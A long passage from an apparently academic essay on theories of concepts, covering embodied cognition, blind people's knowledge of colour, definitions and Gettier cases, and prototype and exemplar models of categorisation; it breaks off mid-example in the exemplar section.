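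Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) did not replicate the effect in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Both of the effect's discoverers took part, and the team fixed its plan in advance. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper sympathetic to the theory, reports that 18 laboratories tested over 1,000 people, enough to detect even a small effect, and that the average effect was close to zero. It adds that the results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, as if the matching movement made some people faster and others slower. The task was also complicated, because participants heard the sentences, sometimes had to withhold a response, and could be told to move in a different direction on each trial.

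The two peaks may deserve study, but the theory predicted that matching would help and made no prediction about whom it would slow down. Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous because, as *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes, the example sentences often end with phrases such as "to you". Participants might have been reacting to those last words rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. The failure doesn't refute Barsalou's theory, which never depended on one experiment, but it removes some of the most cited evidence that movement plays a part in understanding.

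### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth provide a more direct test. Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" and still believe that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave animal names in Braille or print to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Among other tasks, participants sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, agreement between the two groups' piles was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

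The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they had learned what animals look like partly by reasoning from what kind of animal each one is. Ninety per cent said pigeons have feathers, but 30% said elephants have fur and 50% said hippos do, which is a sensible guess because most land mammals have fur. Similar reasoning could explain why more than half correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. Three-quarters of the sighted participants said sharks have skin; the scales are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, but most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

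Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn what animals look like mainly by inferring it from the kind of animal, and less by remembering descriptions. Sighted participants described their colour piles briefly and in much the same words, but their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues argued that if blind people relied on descriptions, they should therefore have agreed with sighted people most about colour, but they agreed least about it.

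That argument assumes that sighted people mention animals' colours in a way that helps blind people learn them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, blind people may know little about these colours because they have had few useful descriptions, and might learn them easily from better ones. Either way, the hippo and giraffe answers are evidence of inference.

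A second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), compared what 20 blind and 19 sighted people understand about colour itself. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), participants named common colours for 54 objects, and only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour, but not two books. They also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, such as a spiky green gem, which none of them could have seen or heard of.

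Blind and sighted participants also gave similar kinds of explanation, even when they disagreed about the colour. In Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Kim recalls that all the sighted participants said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said they are black to absorb heat. Those blind participants had the colour wrong but understood that an animal's colour can help it survive, so they are not much like Locke's blind man, who takes yellow for a texture.

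Hauptman, Keil and colleagues later extended this to man-made things in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. A blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted one mentioned the books at home. Estimates from an older version of GPT-4, trained only on text, had a correlation of 0.5 with those of each group, so text contains some of this information.

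Blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts. They even tend to judge red heavier than yellow, though Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the tendency weaker than in sighted people. But in an earlier experiment described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, yet they didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

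All this fits poorly with the strongest version of Barsalou's theory, in which every concept consists of perceptual traces. Touch can supply the shape of a toy elephant, but only sight can supply its colour, and blind people still reason about colour much as sighted people do. The evidence fits better with a weaker version, in which people's concepts may include perceptual traces when they have them. This would explain why sighted people give more weight to colour than blind people do when they sort fruit.

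### What description can and cannot supply

The evidence suggests that the need for experience varies more often within a single concept than between concepts. Someone who has never seen an elephant can learn from conversation that it is a very large land mammal, and can infer that it has four legs. They can't infer that it is grey or has almost no fur, because a large land mammal could just as well look different, so somebody has to mention these facts. In general, description works well for whatever follows from a thing's kind, cause or purpose, and less well for arbitrary details that sighted people see but seldom mention.

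Sensations are the clearest case of something that description can't fully convey. A blind person can know that ochre is a yellowish-brown colour, that painters use it and that it resembles rust more than it resembles the sky, but they can't pick out an ochre tile by looking and don't know what ochre looks like. Whether they lack the concept depends on what a concept is for. They have only an indirect grounding at best by Harnad's test, which requires detecting the thing, but they lack nothing important for explaining why a stop sign is red.

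These studies show how well people manage without one sense, but they don't show how well a learner could manage without any. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a model that learns from text with a person born blind, since both must infer from words what things look like. But the blind person has stroked a dog, carried shopping and burned a finger, and such experiences, which a text-only model lacks, help them understand many descriptions.

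## Concepts as definitions: the trouble with "unmarried man" and "justified true belief"

Harnad relies on definitions to take a learner from a few grounded names to the rest of a vocabulary, as does the dictionary study that counted how many names the learner would need. The idea that concepts are definitions is much older. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks what piety is and rejects a list of pious people and actions because he wants to know what all pious things have in common. Many later philosophers, from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, assumed that such questions have answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, psychologists and cognitive scientists now almost universally reject the definitional view, though some philosophers still defend versions of it.

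### One list of conditions

On the classical theory, a concept C comes with a list of conditions such that, for anything x:

x falls under C if and only if x meets condition 1, condition 2, and so on up to condition n.

Each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient, so something is a C if and only if it meets them all. A square, for example, is a closed flat figure with four straight sides of equal length and four equal angles. A definition is too narrow if it excludes real members, as "red square figure" excludes blue squares, and too broad if it includes other things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accidentally gives a definition of a square that is too broad. It defines a square as a four-sided regular figure but explains "regular" as having sides of the same length, which lets in any rhombus. Adding "equal angles" is an uncontroversial fix.

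The conditions in a definition have to hold for every possible member of the category, not just the actual ones. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, ask us to suppose that no bachelor wears a wedding ring. Going without a ring would then be true of all bachelors, but it wouldn't be part of the definition, because a bachelor who put on a ring would still be a bachelor. This is why philosophers can test a definition with imaginary cases.

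The theory is attractive because the list that would explain sorting and reference also explains learning. A child who already has the concepts of female and fox can combine them to form the concept of a vixen.

Raatikainen, in *Classical Theory of Concepts*, separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that a concept has a definition, and the other is that anyone who has the concept knows the definition. The second claim is much harder to defend. Evans and Green (2006), in *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models*, note that someone can have the concept of a whale while believing that whales are fish. A defender of definitions could keep only the first claim, but a definition that people don't know could explain only what the concept refers to, not how people learn it or use it to sort things.

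### Is the Pope a bachelor?

The standard example of a definition is that a bachelor is an unmarried man. The Pope is an unmarried man, yet it seems wrong to call him a bachelor. The same goes for Tarzan, who grew up among apes and has never heard of marriage, and for a man who has lived with the same partner for twenty years and has three children with her but never had a wedding. These cases suggest that the definition is too broad. It may also be too narrow. Suppose a man marries a friend so that she can get a visa, never lives with her, and goes on dating other women. He is married, but his friends might well call him a bachelor. (The computer scientist Terry Winograd used a similar example in 1976, in which a man marries to avoid the military draft.)

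The linguist Charles Fillmore thought the definition was fine but relied on many unstated assumptions. In *Frame semantics*, Fillmore (1982) proposed that we understand many words against a simplified picture of social life, which he called a frame. He defined an orphan as a child whose parents are no longer living. This definition has no age limit, yet we wouldn't normally call a man in his twenties an orphan. According to Fillmore, the word belongs to a picture in which children depend on their parents and society must look after those who have none, whereas a man of that age can look after himself. The same picture explains the joke about a young man who murders his parents and then asks the court for mercy because he is an orphan.

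We use "bachelor" against a background picture in which men reach an age when people expect them to marry, and married men live with their wives. The linguist George Lakoff (1987), in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things*, called such a picture an idealised cognitive model. He held that the definition of "bachelor" has clear boundaries wherever life matches the picture. The Pope's Church doesn't expect him to marry, Tarzan has no society to expect it of him, and the other two men have separated living as a couple from being legally married. The picture fits all four cases badly, so we aren't quite sure whether to call these men bachelors.

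A defender of the classical theory can reply that calling the Pope a bachelor is odd but true. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker states from what the speaker implies by stating it. Someone who introduces the Pope as a bachelor implies that he is available, but the falsity of that implication doesn't make the statement false. We would also happily say "he isn't a bachelor, he's the Pope", but we might be rejecting the word "bachelor" without disputing that it is true of him. Fillmore himself pointed out that "he's not stingy, he's thrifty" can reject a way of describing someone without disputing the facts.

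Another option is to improve the definition. Vervaeke and Green (1997) defend the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's suggestion that a bachelor must also be "thought to be marriageable". This rules out priests. It might also explain why people are slow and uncertain when asked whether a priest is a bachelor. They may see that he is an unmarried man but be unsure whether the social condition matters. The new definition still doesn't rule out the man in the long partnership, though, because he is marriageable.

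Experiments on a similar word, "lie", show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) told people short stories and asked whether a character had lied. Vervaeke and Green report that the answers depended on whether the speaker disbelieved the statement, whether the speaker meant to deceive, and whether the statement was false. Falsity mattered least, even though most people define a lie as a false statement. So people's definition of a word can be a poor guide to how they apply it.

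Coleman and Kay also found that many answers fell between a clear yes and a clear no, and concluded that the concept has no sharp boundary. In one story, John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. The linguist Savas Tsohatzidis objected that participants might have hesitated because Mary stated something true and implied something false, rather than because the concept of a lie is vague. The scale also didn't distinguish "not a lie" from "an honest answer". Researchers who asked people to rate the Pope as a bachelor would have the same problem, because a middling score could mean "partly true" or "true, but a strange thing to say".

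The odd-but-true reply seems to me a reasonable defence of the definition as an account of what "bachelor" refers to, but it gives up part of the theory's appeal. If "unmarried man" determines who counts as a bachelor and a picture of social life guides how people use the word, then a single list of conditions no longer explains both.

### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

The reply also assumes that we can separate what "bachelor" means from what people know about bachelors. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, as "Bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, and synthetic if it is true because of facts about the world, as "Bachelors have piles of dirty laundry" would be if it is true at all. A classical theorist needs this distinction to decide which truths about bachelors belong in the definition. But *The encyclopaedic view of meaning* (Evans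 and Green, 2006) reports that many linguists consider any line between a word's core meaning and background knowledge arbitrary.

W. V. Quine had made a more general case in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). We can turn an analytic truth such as "all bachelors are unmarried" into a truth of logic, "all unmarried men are unmarried", if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Two expressions can apply to the same things without being synonyms. As far as we know, every creature with a heart has kidneys, but "creature with a heart" doesn't mean "creature with kidneys". Quine thought it didn't help to require that synonyms necessarily apply to the same things, because we can make sense of that kind of necessity only if we already understand what an analytic truth is. Since synonymy was supposed to explain analytic truth, the explanation is circular, like looking up words in Harnad's Chinese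 dictionary.

Quine also argued that we test our beliefs together. When a prediction fails, we can choose which belief to give up, and no belief is immune to revision just because of its meaning. Raatikainen illustrates this with momentum. Newtonian physicists defined momentum as mass times velocity and found that the total momentum of a system stays the same. Einstein's special relativity implied that these two claims could not both be right. Physicists kept the conservation law and changed the formula they had used as the definition.

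Physicists thought they had learned something about momentum, which is hard to explain if they had only given an old word a new meaning.

Grice and Peter Strawson defended the distinction in 1956 by comparing two remarks. You wouldn't believe a neighbour who told you that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, but if he told you that the child was an adult, you wouldn't know what he meant. People sort new examples like these in much the same way, so there must be some difference for them to pick up on, even if nobody can give a non-circular definition of it. I think this shows that Quine went too far if he meant that there is no difference at all, but it doesn't show that every word has a special set of truths that defines it.

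The philosopher Hilary Putnam took a middle position. He accepted that "bachelor" and "vixen" have definitions, but thought they were unusual because each has just one criterion. Terms such as "momentum" appear in many laws, and scientists may revise any of those laws. If Putnam was right, philosophers' favourite example, "bachelor", tells us little about most other concepts.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

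Knowledge is a more important test, because philosophers have tried so hard to define it. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers the proposal that knowledge is true judgement with an account. True judgement alone isn't enough, since a jury may reach the right verdict after hearing only skilful speeches and hearsay. Socrates goes on to reject the proposal in that dialogue, though he comes closer to accepting something like it in the *Meno*. In its modern form, a person S knows that P if and only if:

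- P is true;
- S believes that P;
- S is justified in believing that P.

The last condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who picks a horse by sticking a pin in the list of runners doesn't know that it will win, even if it does.

Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too.

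In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, but he knows neither fact. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

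In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in a Ford. Smith doesn't know where his other friend, Brown, is, but he picks three cities at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston, and likewise for Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk. Each statement follows from "Jones owns a Ford", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But Jones has sold his Ford and is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona is therefore justified, but true only by luck.

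The definition is too broad. The obvious remedy is to add a condition, perhaps that **knowledge must not depend on a false premise**, since Smith reasons from something false in both cases. Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* (2013) gives a counterexample that John Pollock developed from one of Alvin Goldman's. A driver sees a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. The barn is real, but the locals have put up barn fronts all over the district that look just like barns from the road. The driver hasn't inferred anything from a false belief, and has probably never thought about fake barns, yet many philosophers say that the driver doesn't know it is a barn.

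Goldman proposed in 1967 that **a person knows a fact only if it has a suitable causal connection to their belief**. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge in the Ford case, because Brown's being in Barcelona had no causal connection to Smith's belief. It doesn't explain why the driver lacks knowledge in the barn case, because a real barn caused the driver's belief. It also can't explain how we know that 91 isn't prime if numbers cause nothing, though Goldman had limited his proposal to empirical knowledge.

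Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that, to count as knowledge, **a belief must be sensitive to the truth**, meaning that if P were false, S would not believe it. Fred Dretske had suggested something similar ten years earlier. The driver fails this test, because a barn front in the same place would have produced the same belief. But some people who clearly know something fail it too. Ernest Sosa's example is a man who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. Surely he knows this, yet he would still have believed it if the bag had caught on something on the way down.

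Hauptli also describes the proposal that a person knows something only if **no fact they are unaware of would undermine their justification**. Smith fails this test because learning that Jones had sold the Ford would have destroyed his reason for believing the statement about Barcelona. But facts can be misleading. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson imagined someone who sees Tom steal a library book. The witness doesn't know that Tom's mother has said Tom was miles away and his twin brother was in the library. Hearing this would shake the witness's confidence. But the mother is a liar and there is no twin, so the witness knew all along that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson then had to distinguish facts that really undermine a belief from facts that only seem to.

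By 1983, according to Hauptli, Robert Shope had catalogued 98 examples of the problem.

### A recipe for counterexamples

Linda Zagzebski argued in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) that philosophers could go on producing these examples for ever. Her method works on any definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition, provided that a person can meet the condition and still be wrong. She starts with a case in which a belief meets the condition but is false through bad luck. She then changes the case so that the belief is true through good luck, while the person's reasons stay the same.

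For example, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes that her husband is in the room. The man is actually his brother, who she thought was in another country, so her belief is justified but false. If her husband is also in the room, where she can't see him, her belief is both justified and true, but she still doesn't know that he is there.

The only way to block Zagzebski's recipe is to choose an extra condition that a false belief can never meet. The causal and sensitivity conditions do this, because a false belief has no corresponding fact to cause it and can't be sensitive to its own falsehood, but they fail because of the barn and rubbish chute cases. One could demand that a person's reasons guarantee the truth of the belief, but then we would know very little. Hauptli reports that Michael Williams thinks Gettier's problem is newer than the definition because philosophers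 who took geometry as their model of knowledge didn't think a properly justified belief could be false.

Timothy Williamson concluded in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that we can't analyse knowledge into belief, truth and something else. He accepts that if someone knows something, they believe it and it is true. But a concept can have necessary conditions without being built from them. Everything red is coloured, for example, but any condition we could add to "coloured" to get "red" would already use the idea of red. Williamson proposes taking knowledge as basic and using it to explain evidence and justification.

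He can't prove that nobody will ever find a definition, but his comparison with red explains why someone might keep finding necessary conditions and never complete the list. The philosopher Susan Haack, whom Hauptli quotes, argues instead that we treat knowledge as all or nothing while justification comes in degrees, so there may be no satisfactory place to draw the line. On either view, it was a mistake to expect a set of conditions to define knowledge.

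These arguments depend on people agreeing about the cases. Edouard Machery and colleagues (2017) tested some of them in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and in every country found cases of justified true belief that people did not judge to be knowledge. The barn example, one of the most famous objections to repaired versions of the definition, has less support than Gettier's original objection. David Colaço and colleagues (2014) found that ordinary people tended to say that the person in such a case knows, though less readily than in a normal case.

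These judgements are also awkward for the classical theory because people who reject a definition of knowledge must be judging the case by something other than that definition. The philosopher Stanley Cavell similarly remarked that Socrates's opponents withdraw their definitions because they do know what their words mean.

### Games and paint

Knowledge might be unusually difficult to define, but Ludwig Wittgenstein found similar trouble with the ordinary concept of a game. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and told his readers to look rather than assume there must be something. Many games have winners and losers, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall doesn't win or lose. Patience has only one player. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein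 found overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family, but nothing that all games share.

Smith and Medin point out that failing to find defining features of games doesn't prove there are none, and that one good definition would show there are. They suggest that people may have looked for the wrong sort of feature, such as visible ones, instead of purposes and relations. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits proposed that to play a game is to make a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs. The definition is clever and covers far more than one would expect, but ring-a-ring-a-roses has no obvious obstacle. A defender has to find one or say that it isn't really a game, and the definition becomes less impressive each time a defender has to do this.

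Jerry Fodor, who argued that most single-word concepts have no internal structure, showed in 1981 that even a simple verb like "paint" can be hard to define. "To cover a surface with paint" is too broad, because a paint factory that explodes and covers the people outside hasn't painted them. Requiring a person to do the covering is not enough either. Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but Fodor says that he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. Adding that the person must mainly intend to cover the surface would exclude that case, but it would still include Michelangelo dipping his brush in the paint. He means to cover the bristles, but he isn't painting the brush.

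A defender of the definition could point out that plenty of people say Michelangelo painted the ceiling, or try to say more about his purpose in dipping the brush. But this definition already had an advantage over most, because it could use the noun "paint" to define the verb. If people have definitions in their heads, it is strange that nobody can write this one down.

If understanding a word meant going through its definition, people should take longer to recognise "cousin" than "man", because its definition is longer. Evans and Green report that experiments don't bear this out. Definitions also don't explain typicality, the finding that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. A defender can answer that people use quick clues to recognise a bird and that the definition only determines what really is one. That view is possible, but it again limits definitions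 to determining what a word refers to.

### Where definitions work

Mathematicians have no such trouble with "square" or "prime number". They can decide what a term will mean, and anyone who uses it differently is talking about something else or has made a mistake. If a definition includes an unwanted case, they can agree on a better one. Vague words don't refute the theory either, because a definition can be as vague as the term it defines. "Black cat" has borderline cases because "black" and "cat" do.

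Lawyers also depend on definitions, but they have courts and legislatures to deal with cases that nobody foresaw. In Fillmore's example, A shoots at B, intending to kill him, and kills C instead. In the usual picture of murder, the killer intends to kill the person who dies. The law keeps its definition and adds a rule that transfers A's intention from B to C. It also treats unsigned written agreements as oral ones, because the important difference is whether there is a signature. For most legal purposes the man who married for a visa is married unless a court decides that the marriage is invalid, but his friends have no such authority to consult about whether he is a bachelor.

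Science is a mixed case. Physicists revised their definition of momentum, and Smith and Medin note that biologists disagreed about whether to call the single-celled organism *Euglena*, which moves about and makes chlorophyll, a plant or an animal.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a defence of the classical view, which is that science is unfinished too, and nobody rejects scientific method because physicists still have open questions. It replies that scientists come to agree on a great deal, while philosophers still disagree about the most basic questions concerning freedom, justice and knowledge after more than two thousand years. This is good evidence, though not proof, that most concepts don't have classical definitions. The definitions that succeed come mainly from fields where somebody has the authority to decide what a word means.

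### What this does to Harnad's proposal

Harnad's plan resembles an older one. Raatikainen explains that since Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century, defenders of definitions have widely accepted that some concepts must remain undefined. Locke's basic concepts came from the senses and Harnad's basic words come from detectors, but both need a way to get from these to all other concepts or words.

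Suppose a learner has grounded "true", "belief" and "justified", and then reads that knowledge is justified true belief. The learner will apply "knowledge" correctly nearly all the time, but will wrongly say that Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Like "horse with stripes", the description may be good enough for sorting, but it doesn't determine what the word refers to.

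The dictionary study has a similar weakness. It counts "bachelor" as learnable by a reader who knows "unmarried" and "man", but that reader would apply the word to the Pope. Explaining when people marry and why others take an interest in it could help. But that explanation is a general account of social life, not a definition, and no dictionary puts all of it under "bachelor".

If most single-word concepts have no parts, as Fodor thought, they can't inherit their reference from simpler ones, and each needs its own connection to the world. In a learner's dictionary, most of the words could then need such a connection, instead of a few hundred. The connections needn't all come through the learner's own senses, because Fodor allowed them to run through instruments, books and other people. Harnad can avoid requiring so many connections if a rough description is enough to connect a new word to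 the right things, but he then has to explain how rough the description can be.

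## Concepts as prototypes or stored examples: membership by similarity

If Harnad lets rough descriptions connect new words to the world, he must say how rough they can be. One answer, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, is that a thing belongs to a category if it is similar enough to the typical members, even if it lacks some of their features. Wittgenstein had found only overlapping similarities among games, and the psychologists tried to measure such similarities and explain how people use them.

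### Features, weights and a threshold

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, lists what a theory based on prototypes, or summaries of typical features, needs: a set of features, a measure of how similar an item is to that set, and a threshold that turns the measure into a yes or no. In the simplest version each feature has a weight, and an item's score is the total weight of the features it has:

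score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and f₁(x) is 1 if x has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The item x counts as a member if its score reaches the threshold.

Suppose that someone's prototype of a bird gives feathers a weight of 4, flying 3, a beak 2, laying eggs 2 and singing 1, with a threshold of 6. A robin has all five features and scores 12. A penguin has feathers and a beak and lays eggs, so it scores 8 and counts as a bird, though not a very good example of one. A bat flies but has none of the other features, so it scores 3 and doesn't count. No single feature is necessary, since an animal lacking only feathers, the feature with the largest weight, would still score 8. If we raised the threshold to 12, every feature would become necessary, so a classical definition is a special case of this model.

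Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006) uses the model to explain several things that the definitional view has trouble explaining. People say that birds fly, although they know that penguins don't, because flying is part of the prototype. They find it hard to state a rule for what counts as a bird because many different combinations of features reach the threshold. Birds that score far above the threshold seem more typical than birds that barely reach it, and people hesitate over items that score close to it.

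A prototype is a set of features, not a picture or the best member of the category. A prototype of apples can include red, green and yellow, though a single apple with all three colours would be strange. The features don't have to be visible, and can include what a thing is for, what is inside it and what its parents were.

### Why a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin

Psychologists usually measure typicality by asking people to rate how good an example of a category something is, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) review what these ratings predict in *Typicality*. When people list birds, they name typical ones earlier and more often. They are also quicker to confirm that a typical bird is a bird, and they learn typical members of a new category more easily. Typicality also affects reasoning. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people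 learn that either robins or penguins have more potassium in their blood than humans do. Those who learn this about robins are more willing to conclude that it is true of all birds.

Some striking evidence comes from patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge. Dieciuc and Folstein describe patients who classed a butterfly, but not a penguin, as a bird. Asked to draw animals from memory, patients left the hump off a camel and gave a duck four legs. They seem to remember what is typical of animals in general for longer than they remember the details that set one animal apart.

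None of this explains what makes something typical. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that an item is typical if it shares many features with other members of its category and few with members of other categories. They tested the first part of this proposal on six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), each with 20 items ranging from very typical (chair, as furniture) to very atypical (telephone, as furniture). Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, with a minute and a half per item, so every item received lists from 20 students. Two judges then removed obviously false attributes. If students had listed an attribute for one item but not for another that obviously had it, the judges added it to the second.

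Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

| Attribute | Orange | Apple | Lemon | Olive | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| juicy | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| round | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| sweet | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| thick peel | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
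| sour | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| has a stone | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| oily | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| **Score** | **10** | **8** | **6** | **5** | |

The apple, the lemon and the olive each have three attributes, but the apple scores highest because other fruits share more of its attributes. In the real data, typical and atypical items also had about the same number of attributes, but fewer other items shared the attributes of the atypical ones.

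Rosch and Mervis then ranked the 20 items in each category by this score and compared the ranking with one based on other students' typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
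| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, the students listed just one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and in the other two they listed none. The attribute that all the fruits shared was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Yet when Rosch and Mervis told people about this, most insisted that the members must have many features in common, even though they couldn't name any. The last two columns of the table suggest that this is because people who hear "vehicle" think of cars and buses, which have a lot in common, and forget about skates and lifts.

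The correlations don't show that shared features cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, though students saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order. No letter appears in all six strings, but the two central strings, the third and fourth, share the most letters with the rest. Students learned to tell this kind of category from another that used different letters. They made an average of 2.8 errors on each central string and 5.5 on each of the two outermost strings. After practice, they recognised the central strings in 560 milliseconds and the outermost in 692. They also judged the central strings to be the best examples. In a further experiment, strings that shared letters with the rival category were harder to learn and seemed less typical. Nobody had seen these categories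 before the experiment, so the overlap of letters must have produced the differences.

Rosch and Mervis stressed that family resemblance described how categories are structured, not the mental process people use to sort things. Hampton notes that Rosch later doubted that people store prototypes.

### Is a bookend furniture?

If membership depends on reaching a threshold, items near the threshold should be hard to classify. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The students answered the same questions again in a later session. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and many changed their answers.

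Verheyen, White and Égré report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019) that 17% of all answers differed from the majority's answer to the same question, and that students changed 12% of their answers after a month. In a later replication, the figures were 19% and 10%. According to Hampton, people changed their minds about atypical items up to a quarter of the time.

Someone might change their mind because their threshold has moved or because they have started to use different features. A person who thinks of sports as competitive games will count chess and may leave out hiking, while one who thinks of sports as physical effort will do the opposite. Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students to sort 132 items twice, a month apart, and used a statistical model to infer which criterion each student was using. For sports, 59 students changed at least one answer, but only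 14 of them appeared to have switched criterion. So the weights in a person's prototype may change as well as the threshold.

Hampton reanalyzed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to see whether typicality could predict these decisions. Across 482 items, an item's typicality had a correlation of 0.89 with the proportion of students who accepted it as a member. Some decisions were easy to predict because the students all agreed, for example that a car is not an animal. But for the 324 items on which the students disagreed, his predictions still had a correlation of 0.85 with their decisions.

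However, students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality ratings predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Hampton suggests that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality and more to a thing's underlying nature when they decide what it is. Changing the weights in this way lets him keep the prototype theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless there is an independent way to find out the weights for each task.

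The disagreements don't prove that the categories have no sharp boundaries. People asked to rank rivers by length would also disagree and change their minds, although every river has a length. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words such as "heap" and "vehicle" likewise have precise boundaries, but that nobody knows exactly where they are. Few people believe that there is a hidden fact about bookends. Still, McCloskey and Glucksberg could only measure people's judgements, and these would look much the same whether the boundary was missing or unknown.

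### Remembering birds instead of summarising them

People might judge similarity without having a prototype. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store individual examples, or exemplars, and classify a new item only by comparing it with them. On this view, an unfamiliar bird reminds us of similar animals we have met, and we call it a bird because those were birds.

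Robert Nosofsky turned this into a more general mathematical model. Each item is a point in a space whose dimensions are features that vary, such as size or brightness. Similarity falls as distance grows:

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × distance(x, y))

The number c controls how quickly similarity falls. If c is 1, every extra unit of distance reduces similarity to about 37% of what it was. When there are two categories, A and B, the probability that a person puts a new item x in A is:

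P(A) = (summed similarity of x to A's members) ÷ (summed similarity of x to all members of A and B)

Prototype and exemplar models usually classify an item the same way, because an item near the middle of a cluster is also near most of its members. They can disagree when a category is spread out. Suppose items differ only in length, A's members have lengths 0 and 10, and B's have lengths 4 and 7. If each prototype is the average of its category, A's is 5 and B's is 5.5, so a new item of length 5 belongs in A. If the new item is compared with the stored members instead, it belongs in B, because it is closer to both of B's members than to either of A's.

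The exemplar model compares the new item with each stored one, here with c = 1.

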